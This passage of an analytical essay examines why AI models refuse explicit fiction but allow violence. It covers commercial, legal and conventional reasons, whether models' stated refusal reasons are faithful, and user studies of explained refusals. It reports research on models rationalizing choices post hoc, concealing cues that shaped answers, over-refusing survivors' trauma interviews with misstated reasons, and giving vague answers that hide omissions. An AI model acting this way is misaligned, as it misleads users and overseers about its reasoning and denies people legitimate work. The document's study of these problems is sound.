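*An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that described imaginary games and varied whether the player committed murder or molestation, whether the victim was an adult or a child, and how realistic the game looked. Participants judged murder and molestation differently, but, unexpectedly, whether the victim was a child made no significant difference in most conditions. *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (Hemmingsen, 2024) adds that the participants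 found both acts unacceptable and molestation more so.

So people say they react this way because a child is involved, but that may not be the cause. They seem to be responding to the difference between sexual assault and killing. That finding doesn't apply to the novelist's request, because both adults in the love scene consent.

A developer can keep an absolute rule about minors without settling any of this. The law in many countries supports the rule, although countries differ on whether the law covers purely written fiction. Hardly any users will demand a philosophical defence. But the dilemma should make us less confident that an obvious line has an obvious reason. If a developer leaves users to work out the reason, they may have only a strong conviction that the line is right.

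### When the reason is money

In the summer of 2025, Valve's Steam, the dominant store for PC games, and itch.io, which specialises in independent games, gave an unusually clear example of a commercial reason. On 11 July the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* reports that the group based its figure of "hundreds" of such games on tags that users had added. The organisations that co-signed the letter didn't answer when asked whether they had tried to verify the figure.

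Within days Steam had banned "certain kinds of adult content". It attributed the change to the payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, and told developers they now had to meet those companies' standards. Engadget's *VILE* reports that Steam removed hundreds of games.

Itch.io went further by taking all its adult content out of its search and browsing pages on 24 July, as WN Hub's *Itch.io has removed the visibility of all adult NSFW content* (2025) reports. But it only hid the games and did not delete them. Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* (2025) dropped the word "banned" from its headline after Itch.io's owner corrected it. GosuGamers' *Itch.io follows Steam in removing adult games amid pressure from payment processors* adds that the pages were to stay hidden during an audit, after which creators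 would have to confirm that their work met the payment companies' rules.

Suppose a customer had asked itch.io why it hid sexual games but still displayed violent ones. The site could have answered that its payment processors objected to sexual content but not to violence. That answer passes the contrast test, and it is believable because it doesn't make itch.io look good.

Only the commercial reason covered everything itch.io hid. Collective Shout had complained about rape, incest and child abuse, but the site hid every adult game, including any about affectionate couples. A moral reason, such as opposition to sexual violence, would not have explained to the author of a gentle erotic game why the site hid it.

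The commercial reason had two weaknesses. Customers could still ask why the payment companies drew the line where they did, and neither shop could answer on the companies' behalf. The reason also explained why a line existed without giving creators much idea of what they could still sell. Engadget notes that the exact rules weren't public, and describes a horror game, *VILE: Exhumed*, that was removed from sale although Engadget judged that it contained nothing objectionable.

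Payment rules or the rules of the app stores that distribute its product could put an AI company in the same position. There is no sign that such rules led the assistant to refuse the novelist. If they had, the assistant could give a short, true answer: "The companies we depend on for payments restrict explicit sexual content but don't restrict violence in the same way."

### Convention, as the models have learned it

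Several of these reasons rest on a social convention. Many people, particularly in the United States, accept more violence than sex in entertainment. Alito appealed to this convention in *Brown*, writing that American society has long treated many depictions of killing and maiming as suitable for popular entertainment, while centuries of obscenity law had produced generally accepted norms about sex. Yu and colleagues, whose study of challenged books found many more warnings than refusals, offer evidence that language models have learned something similar.

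The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their replies about challenged books and 44.5% of their replies about unchallenged books. They mentioned violence more often for unchallenged books (86%, against 76% for challenged books), even though those books drew fewer warnings. All six models, two of them Chinese, showed the same pattern of warnings. The researchers see a shared design philosophy in this, but they also note that training data would include news and library debates about these books, so every model could have learned the same American controversies.

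They then tried to measure whether the models exaggerate the link between controversy and sex. Their measure borrows from a theory of stereotypes, which holds that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait sets that group apart. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

mention rate for challenged books = C + γ × (C − U)

Here C is the share of challenged books that contain sexual content, and U is the share of unchallenged books that do. If γ (gamma) is zero, the models mention sexual content as often as it occurs in challenged books, and if γ is positive, they mention it more often than that. From challenge records and a manual check of a fifth of the books, the researchers estimated C at 65% and U at 5%, a difference of 60 points. They put γ at about 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives a mention rate of 65 + 0.22 × 60, or roughly 78%, and at 0.53 for GPT-4o,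 which gives roughly 97%.

These figures don't quite support the researchers' conclusion, because the formula uses the mention rate for challenged books and ignores the rate for the others. Averaged over all six models, replies about unchallenged books mentioned sexual content 44.5% of the time, about nine times the estimated true rate. The gap between the two groups was 43 points in the replies but 60 in the books. Exaggerating the difference would have made the gap wider in the replies, so the models seem instead to bring up sex too readily with every book.

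Some of that may come from the method. The researchers counted keywords, so a reply assuring a parent that a book contained no sex could count as a mention. Some prompts also encouraged the model to raise the subject, and the one that produced the largest gap in warnings asked it to explain why the book had been challenged. Describing *Lolita* to a librarian is also a different task from writing a love scene, so the study can't show that the same convention produced the refusal the novelist received. It does make that explanation plausible, at least for a model trained largely on American arguments.

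### Is convention a good enough reason?

An honest answer based on convention might be, "Many people who use or regulate services like this object more strongly to explicit sex than to violence, and the company follows that convention." This passes the contrast test because the objection to sex is in fact stronger. The model also avoids telling the novelist that consensual sex is worse than torture, which would be hard to defend, and avoids citing research that doesn't exist. If the developer did simply follow custom, giving a grander reason would be less honest.

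Convention may also help people predict a rule. Alito argued that long experience of obscenity law gives people a rough shared sense of when sexual content goes too far, but that there is no similar consensus about violence. On that view, a developer can state a limit on explicit sex more clearly than a limit on excessive gore. Breyer disagreed, seeing no reason why "kill", "maim" and "dismember" should be harder to understand than "nudity", and noting that art and literature contain at least as much physical love as violence. He added that the Court had turned to community standards for sex because nobody could spell the norms out. Alito's argument is stronger for the extremes than for ordinary commercial fiction, where readers regularly encounter both sex and violence and disagree about both.

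The main objection to convention is that it explains the line without justifying it. Hemmingsen draws this distinction for the gamer's dilemma. A psychologist could correctly explain why people judge two virtual acts differently without showing that they are right to do so.

Some of the explanations that Hemmingsen collects would undermine the convention if they were true. One is that people have learned to react to a taboo more strongly than the act deserves. Another is that constant exposure to simulated violence has made it seem acceptable when it isn't, which would mean the convention is wrong about the torture scene. A further explanation is that players can understand a virtual killer's motives, such as rage or greed, but not a paedophile's. Even if this justifies the restriction in the case involving minors, it gives no reason to restrict the novelist's lovers, whose motives nearly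 every adult reader will understand.

Custom can also protect prejudice. New York's 1965 statute listed "homosexuality" in its definition of sexual conduct, alongside masturbation and intercourse. A quarter of the challenged books in the study by Yu and colleagues had drawn complaints over LGBTQ themes. If a developer restricts explicit sex because people complain about it, by the same reasoning it would have to treat a gay love story more cautiously than a straight one. If it refuses, it is following the convention only where it has some further reason to agree with it, and the novelist wants to hear that reason.

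Reputation raises the same problem. A company may fear a screenshot of an explicit scene more than a screenshot of torture because it expects more people to be offended, so its reason still rests on convention, with the company's own interest added. Reputation also passes the contrast test too easily, because a developer can defend almost any line by saying that the other choice would embarrass it. To make the reason informative, the developer would have to say who would object and to what. OpenAI's abandoned adult mode suggests that such pressure can be real, though fear of embarrassment may not have driven the revolt against it.

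Citing convention is still a better answer to the novelist than giving a reason that fails the contrast test. If the assistant says "We follow a common convention about sex," the novelist has something true to disagree with. If it says "We have to protect children" instead, the novelist would naturally ask about the torture, and the assistant would have to cite the convention anyway.

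## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the assistant tells the novelist that it declined the love scene because it can't confirm users' ages, and that the age-check laws its developer follows cover sexual material but not violence. That answer passes the contrast test, but it could be false, because the assistant might have declined even if it had known the user was an adult. An explanation is faithful only if the stated reason is what caused the refusal, and a model can write a sensible reason without having acted on it.

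### How a fluent reason can be false

A language model writes its reply in order, and the refusal usually comes first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a model that doesn't reason before answering has to settle whether to refuse before its first word, because "Sorry" and "Sure" begin different replies. The model writes its reason after that, so the sentence stating the reason played no part in the decision. The reason may still be correct, just as a person can decide quickly and explain accurately afterwards.

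Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether this affects refusals in four small open models, using 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they had the model write five separate chains of reasoning, then generated five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed with one another much more than replies from different chains did, so the reasoning influences whether these models refuse.

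A model's written reasoning can also justify a choice that the reasoning didn't produce. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found this in two small models choosing whether to use a software tool, though it didn't test refusals. The researchers could usually predict the choice from a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the models towards the opposite choice, the choice flipped in up to 79% of cases, and the reasoning often supported the new choice. In one example, a user asks to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool controls the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music, but after the alteration it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

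Sometimes a refusal comes from a content filter rather than the model. If a filter blocked the love scene and the novelist asks why, the assistant can only guess unless the developer tells it what the filter detected.

The model may also never have learned the developer's motive. Of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had been trained to recall written safety policies and reason about them. Two others were trained to imitate about 800,000 samples from a larger DeepSeek model and had no documented safety training of their own. The larger model had trained on 106,000 prompts marked safe or unsafe, labels that don't include reasons. Even a model trained on the written policy can learn from it only the reasons it includes, and OpenAI's published rule on erotica includes none.

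### How accurately models explain themselves

Research on this problem grew rapidly in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that a hidden cue could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Newer studies still find this problem. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), models given a hint defended the answer it suggested without mentioning the hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that changed its verdict on a moral question to match the user's opinion but left that opinion out of its reasoning. After training designed to make its reasoning more faithful, the model disclosed that it was deferring to the user.

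The broadest recent test has a more encouraging result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

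score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an observer who was right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them would have gained 9 of the 30 available points, a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

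Most of that information, however, didn't depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell only slightly. In the GPT-5 family, which had the largest gap, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%. An assistant explaining its own refusal may likewise add little to what a well-informed outsider could say.

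The explanations were also least useful on moral questions, scoring 6% on dilemmas about whom a car should hit and 43% on diabetes questions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. All the questions had two possible answers, so these rates don't apply directly to refusals in fiction, but a question about why sex is worse than torture seems more like the car dilemmas than the diabetes questions.

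Larger models don't reliably give more faithful explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that faithfulness improved with size within each family of models. Mayne and colleagues found the same among the smaller open models but no clear trend among the commercial ones.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. The models were right between 80% and 96% of the time, but only between 56% and 79% of the time on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An explicit scene in a serious novel may well be such a request, although Gondil's ten topics didn't include sexual content. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating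 to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98% of those, whereas GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong. Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining it, since anyone who has used these assistants can guess that they will decline a bomb recipe without knowing anything about how they do it.

### Refusals whose stated grounds don't fit

In one study, models gave reasons for refusing that misdescribed the material. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries. On average the models refused 44% of requests, although the researchers had explained that the task was research. The most common objection was that the accounts of violence were too graphic. In other refusals, the models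 declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or to "sexualize or objectify" the survivors. Those last two reasons were wrong, because the men were describing violence they had suffered and the researchers were asking about their experience.

The models may have classified the interviews as glorifying violence, in which case their explanation accurately reported a mistake. Or something else may have triggered the refusals, and the models attached a stock reason. The second possibility is plausible because explicit language and African American English, especially one racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal, even when nobody used the slur as an insult. The study doesn't show which happened, because the researchers sorted the stated reasons by keyword and didn't test them. Either way, the refusals did harm, because survivors' accounts dropped out of the analysis with their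 content given as the reason. The models had only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so a leading assistant would probably refuse far less.

A model can also discuss a rule intelligently without the discussion affecting what it does. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help getting round rules set by governments, landlords, employers and others. Some rules were sound, but most were unjust, absurd, wrongly applied or open to a justified exception. Across 18 configurations, models refused 75.4% of requests to evade the defective rules. The researchers call this blind refusal, meaning refusal regardless of whether the rule deserves obedience. Danger doesn't fully explain these refusals, because the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that needed no hazardous knowledge.

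Models engaged with what might be wrong with the rule in 56.5% of refusals and 57.5% of all replies about defective rules. These figures imply that models helped in about 26% of cases where they engaged and about 23% where they didn't, so considering whether a rule was unjust made very little difference to whether they helped.

Whether a rule was just did seem to matter somewhat, since the models helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade sound rules. "Engaging" also meant treating the question as open, so it included replies that considered an objection and rejected it. The model that graded the replies labeled them as engaging more often than human reviewers did, which may hide a stronger link. Even so, what a model writes about a rule seems to be a poor guide to why the model follows it.

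The rules in that study came from third parties, whereas the novelist is objecting to the developer's own rule. With its own rules, a developer deliberately keeps what the assistant does somewhat separate from what it argues. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, it is a violation if a user talks the assistant into calling the line arbitrary and writing the erotica. An assistant may therefore concede the novelist's point and still decline, but it shouldn't then present any arguments it made for the line as the cause of the refusal.

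### Testing a reason by editing the request

If a reason produced a refusal, removing the reason should change the result. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on a simpler task. In one example, a model had to pick the film whose director died later. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding a sentence about a Chilean football season instead didn't change the model's answer.

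A developer could adapt the method to refusals:

1. Collect requests that the assistant refused for the same stated reason.
2. Edit each request, or the information supplied with it, so that the reason no longer applies.
3. Make a second version with an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place.
4. Send the original and both edited versions several times each, and count how often the refusal lifts.
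5. Subtract the result for the irrelevant edits from the result for the relevant ones.

If the stated reason is that the assistant can't confirm ages, the relevant edit could add a line to the developer's instructions saying that the account holder has passed an age check. The irrelevant edit could add a line saying that the account holder has confirmed an email address. The novelist can't run this version of the test, because typing "I'm an adult" doesn't confirm their age.

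Suppose, with invented figures, that a model stops refusing after 30 of 100 edits relevant to its stated reason and 10 of 100 irrelevant ones. The irrelevant edits measure how often any edit, or chance, changes the answer. The difference, about 20 percentage points, is the effect of the stated reason. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. If the model had stopped refusing after 28 of the irrelevant edits, the stated reason would have explained almost nothing.

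In the invented example, the model still refuses 70 of the 100 requests after the stated reason is removed. Telling all 100 users "I declined because I can't confirm your age" would suggest that an age check would have got them the scene, which is untrue for most of them. Age may still have mattered in those 70 cases, because a refusal can have two causes, either of which is enough, and so remain when only one is removed. The developer could check by removing both together.

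Each request needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers to the same request and different explanations for the same answer. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Rerunning the unedited requests shows how many refusals would have turned into compliance without any edit.

Rastogi's results show that such a test is delicate. With three open models, only the relevant sentence changed the model's choice in 25 of about 380 cases, and only the irrelevant one did in 7, a ratio of 3.57. With three further models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. In another run, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than when it was added to one the model hadn't mentioned, so both edits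 belong in the same place.

Scoring can go wrong as well. Rastogi's first program for reading the replies sometimes recorded an option the model had rejected as the one it chose, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. Refusals are at least as hard to score, because an assistant may decline the explicit scene and write one that fades to black. Gondil's accuracy figures for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 points depending on whether partial refusals counted. A developer has to decide which replies count before looking at the results.

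Passing the test doesn't prove that the reason caused the original refusal. As Rastogi notes, an edit may also change the model's response by drawing attention to something or by making the text less natural. But a reason that fails the test has little to support it, and a developer can find that out with a few hundred requests.

### When the reason fails

If a reason fails the test, the assistant should stop giving it as the cause of the refusal. The safest replacement is a category statement, which says less but is at least true. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

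The assistant could also say, "I don't know why the line is there, and anything I told you would be a guess." This is a better answer when someone has asked directly, because it shows that the assistant isn't withholding a reason. It would be strange to add this to every refusal, and it would be false if the developer had published the reason and the assistant had access to it.

If a written rule covers the request, citing it is usually even better. "The published rules for this service restrict explicit scenes and include no explanation" gives the novelist something to check and a company to complain to. Li and colleagues, who found that refusals rarely cite policy, see citing it as a way of shifting responsibility from the model to its makers. In the novelist's case, the responsibility does belong to the makers. The assistant must still describe the rule accurately, including any exception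 for artistic work, and it shouldn't cite a rule that doesn't cover the scene.

Developers can also try to make the explanations more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to say whether its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt. In the refusal experiments, that part described the user's role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. The training also changed the model's behaviour slightly, so some of the answers it had learned to give about itself became outdated. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 63% of the time. This worked only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. The result is promising for assistants whose rules change often, but the model learned to say only whether a detail mattered, not why it mattered,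 which is what the novelist wants to know.

### A true reason that the model never used

This may seem to demand too much of the assistant. The clerk in a New York stationery shop could have refused to sell a magazine to a sixteen-year-old and truthfully explained that the legislature wanted to protect children, even if the clerk only wanted to avoid a fine. Similarly, a developer's reason for a rule can be true even if the model learned the rule by imitation.

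This is a good defence, provided the assistant presents the reason as the company's, as in "The company restricts explicit scenes because it can't confirm ages." If it says "I declined because I was worried about your age," it is making a claim about the model, which the edit test may show to be false. The company's reason is also more useful to the novelist, who mostly wants to know why the rule exists.

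The reason for a rule explains a refusal only if the rule caused the refusal. One of the models that Kim and Kim trained declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, and its developer's policy on explosives would not have explained that. The novelist can check for this problem by removing the explicit detail from the scene. If the assistant still declines, the rule on explicit content didn't cause the refusal.

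Testing a model with edited requests can't show whether the company is telling the truth about its motives. To check that, people need to see internal records or watch what the company does when circumstances change. For example, if a company says it restricts explicit scenes because it can't confirm users' ages, but keeps the restriction for adults once it can, the stated reason was at most part of the real one.

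## What experiments show about explained refusals

Once the developer has a reason that fits the line, and the edit test suggests it's the real one, they still have to decide whether it does any good to tell users like the novelist, whose love scene the assistant declined. Researchers have compared refusals with and without reasons several times since 2024, and have found fairly consistently that a reason makes a refusal less annoying. They have said much less about whether it makes a rule seem less arbitrary, which is what the novelist's question is about.

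### Curt refusals and explained ones

In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues had about 105 people judge four ways of turning down a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. They ran one study on requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and another on requests its policies forbade. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting one.

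A brief denial lacks several things, including a reason, an offer of help and any sign of effort, so its poor ratings don't show which of these people missed. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated some of these factors. In the study, 480 Americans each sent two requests to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. The requests sounded harmless, such as asking for classic jokes or for ways to light a fire without matches. Participants had to imagine a motive for each request, such as wanting jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting jokes to offend people with.

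The researchers used GPT-4o to write the replies in advance, in five styles. Four were a full answer, a refusal without a reason, a refusal with a reason, and a refusal that pointed to something related. The fifth, which they call partial compliance, was a deliberately vague answer with no acknowledgment that anything was left out. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression results.

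| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised people's ratings of the chatbot's transparency by about 1.5 points but their satisfaction by only about 0.8, which left most of their dissatisfaction in place. Satisfaction was far higher with the vague partial answer, so the researchers recommended it.

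That recommendation is hard to accept in the novelist's case. An assistant following it would write a tame love scene and let the novelist believe this was its best attempt, which would break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's honesty rules. Yet participants rated the vague answer the most transparent of the four ways of holding back. The rating therefore measures whether a reply felt open, since people can't notice an omission the chatbot has hidden from them.

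A model that gives partial help honestly would say what it was leaving out. OpenAI calls a reply like this a safe completion, in which the model briefly says why it can't answer in full and then gives the help that is allowed. Zheng and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show how much of the vague answer's advantage would remain if the model admitted the omission. In the redirections they tested, the model did admit it was refusing, and these scored about the same on satisfaction as refusals with a reason. But a redirection offered related material, whereas a scene that fades to black gives the novelist most of what they asked for.

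### How much the user's motive matters

Zheng and colleagues expected people's motives to affect how they reacted to a refusal, but found almost no overall effect. The style of the reply accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought it was, while motive accounted for 0.04%. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what people expected the chatbot to share. This last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person gave both ratings moments apart, and saying that a reply met your expectations is close to saying that you were satisfied with it.

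The researchers' coefficients, added together, show that people with innocent motives were less satisfied with being refused than people with malicious ones in three of the four styles, as one would expect, and equally satisfied in the fourth, the vague answer. The researchers, however, write that people with malicious motives reacted worse. With an innocent motive, average satisfaction was about 1.7 for a bare refusal and 2.5 for an explained one. With a malicious motive, it was about 2.4 and 3.1. A reason therefore helped both groups by roughly the same amount.

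This is somewhat encouraging for a developer that can't tell a novelist from someone with worse intentions, since it can give everyone the same explanation. However, the participants were only pretending to want what they asked for. Someone told to imagine compiling a joke book loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, but a refusal can take hours of a novelist's time or leave them without a chapter they needed.

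### When refusals pile up

A novelist writing a romance-heavy thriller might run into the same rule a dozen times. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar and colleagues tested whether explaining refusals still helps when they become frequent. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that appeared on the screen as if an AI system were typing them.

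The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group never saw a refusal, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four. In each pair, only one group got reasons for the refusals. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were plausible falsehoods, which the researchers generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some refusals stated only that the system was unable to answer the question, while others also gave a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. When refusals were rare, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant,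 so a reason helped less in the groups that saw more refusals.

It's less clear that frequency was the cause. The system gave only two stock reasons, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once, and people who saw four read each twice. The benefit may have faded because the system kept refusing, or because it kept repeating itself. An assistant could avoid the repetition by giving its reason once and keeping later refusals short, but it can't refuse much less often without changing the rule.

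Even the best score, 1.91, is poor. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with any kind of refusal, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. People seem to care a good deal about getting an answer at all.

These refusals were also all for lack of knowledge, not because of a content rule, which limits what we can learn from them about the novelist. The novelist can argue with a rule, but a user can hardly argue with a system that says it doesn't know something. A user who reads "The information conflicts" also learns something useful, that the evidence is mixed, while a novelist who reads "We can't confirm ages" learns only about the company, not the love scene.

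At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items covering trust, competence, warmth and usefulness. Those ratings didn't differ detectably between the five groups, so reasons improved people's view of a particular refusal without improving their view of the system. However, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated refusing systems lower than the one that always answered, whether or not the refusals came with reasons.

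Another result is more favourable to explanations. The researchers asked all participants how they felt about AI refusals in general, for example whether a refusal was a sign of failure. Those who had received reasons were less negative, whether their refusals had been rare or frequent. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but if it holds up, giving reasons may have a benefit that doesn't show up in people's ratings of the refusals themselves.

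### Refusals on moral grounds

People seem to react worse when a model refuses on ethical grounds than when it can't help for technical reasons. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) trained a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better reply. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, and many contests ended in ties. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds, which include legal and safety concerns, won 8%, and 4% when the other model had answered the question.

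The two kinds of refusal were replies to different questions, which may explain part of that difference. But the difference remained after Pasch adjusted for the models, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt. With those adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. The gains that Nahar and colleagues found for "I don't have enough information" may therefore not carry over to "our rules don't allow it".

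Users were more forgiving when the reason for refusing was obvious. Ethical refusals won 15% of contests when the prompt concerned illegal activity, and 7% when an automated moderation tool had not flagged the prompt. The unflagged prompts accounted for 70% of all ethical refusals and included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Pasch also reports figures for the novelist's two categories. Ethical refusals won 5% of the time for both sexual and violent prompts. If users shared the convention that sex is more objectionable than violence, they might be more willing to accept refusals of sexual prompts, but the win rates are the same. However, there were only 42 sexual prompts, so 5% means about two wins. The two categories also have identical percentages for losses and ties, as do two overlapping categories of illegal activity, so a copying error is possible. This evidence is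 too weak to show what users think about the line between sex and violence.

The phrasing of an ethical refusal also mattered. Refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning, and those one standard deviation more similar to the user's prompt had a 1.6-point higher chance. Pasch concludes that models should offer context, reasons or alternatives. That's a reasonable guess, but Pasch didn't record whether refusals contained reasons, and length doesn't distinguish a long, moralizing refusal from a long, helpful explanation.

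Moralizing may even be part of the problem. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then use moral language to make the matter seem more serious. If users dislike being judged, that would help explain the penalty in the Arena votes, though the votes alone don't show why people cast them. It would also mean that some reasons are worse than none. For example, an assistant that told the novelist a love scene was harmful would probably annoy them more than one that refused without giving a reason.

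### What people do after a refusal

Ratings and votes record opinions, but people who complain about a refusal may keep using the assistant. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used large public logs of real conversations to study whether people sent another message after a refusal.

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the randomness in how models choose their words. In one log, for example, ten conversations open with the same request for an episode, based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote the story once. Because the request was the same, any systematic difference in what such users did next should come from the refusal. Kireyev combined comparisons of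 near-identical requests like these with a statistical adjustment for the content and riskiness of all the other requests.

Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of a model and a set of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six. With the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points among riskier requests, so a figure from one product may not apply to another.

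Kireyev split the refusals of one version of GPT-4 Turbo by length. The shorter ones led to a loss of 16.6 points and the longer ones to a loss of 9.6. This result agrees with the Arena votes and has the same weakness, since a long refusal doesn't necessarily contain a reason.

A user sending another message after a refusal isn't always a good sign, either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages typed after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. If an explanation kept the novelist talking, a developer would want to know whether they had moved on to the next chapter or were still arguing about the refusal.

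### Would any "because" do?

If users respond better to longer refusals whatever the refusals contain, they may be reacting to the presence of an explanation and paying little attention to its content. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from a 1978 psychology paper by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier.

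When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request to use the copier. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised that to 94%. Adding "because I have to make copies", which is no reason since everyone at a copier has to make copies, raised it to 93%. With 20 pages, only 24% agreed to either the plain request or the one with the empty reason, while 42% agreed when given the real reason.

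An empty reason worked when little was at stake but failed when saying yes meant a real wait. People often cite only the first half of this result. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did pay attention to the reason itself, and were more willing to agree when it was outside the requester's control.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in an app that recommended food. People who received them reported about as much trust in the app as people who received real explanations. But the study had only 30 participants across three groups, far too few to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

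A category statement can come close to an empty reason. If the assistant tells the novelist that it can't write the scene because the scene is sexually explicit, it is mostly repeating the request, much like "because I have to make copies", though it does identify which part of the request led to the refusal. The copier results suggest that this reason might satisfy someone who wanted a slightly ruder limerick, but that a novelist who needs the chapter would examine it more closely. This is an extrapolation, because the person at the copier gave a reason for asking a favour, while the assistant would be giving a reason for refusing one.

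None of the experiments on refusals establishes whether the content of the reason matters. Zheng and colleagues compared explained refusals with shorter bare ones, so length could have caused part of the effect. Nahar and colleagues found no difference between their two reasons, which could mean either that any reason would do or that both were good reasons. Neither team included the group needed to tell these possibilities apart, one that read an empty reason of the same length, such as "I'm unable to answer that question, as it is one that I can't provide an answer to."

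The reasons in the Nahar experiment were untrue, however. The researchers scripted the refusals and assigned reasons to them, so no system had searched for information and found it conflicting. Satisfaction still rose, at least when refusals were rare. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar effect for answers. Participants who could not check an AI's answers were more likely to accept them, right or wrong, when shown either the model's written reasoning or an explanation it produced afterwards.

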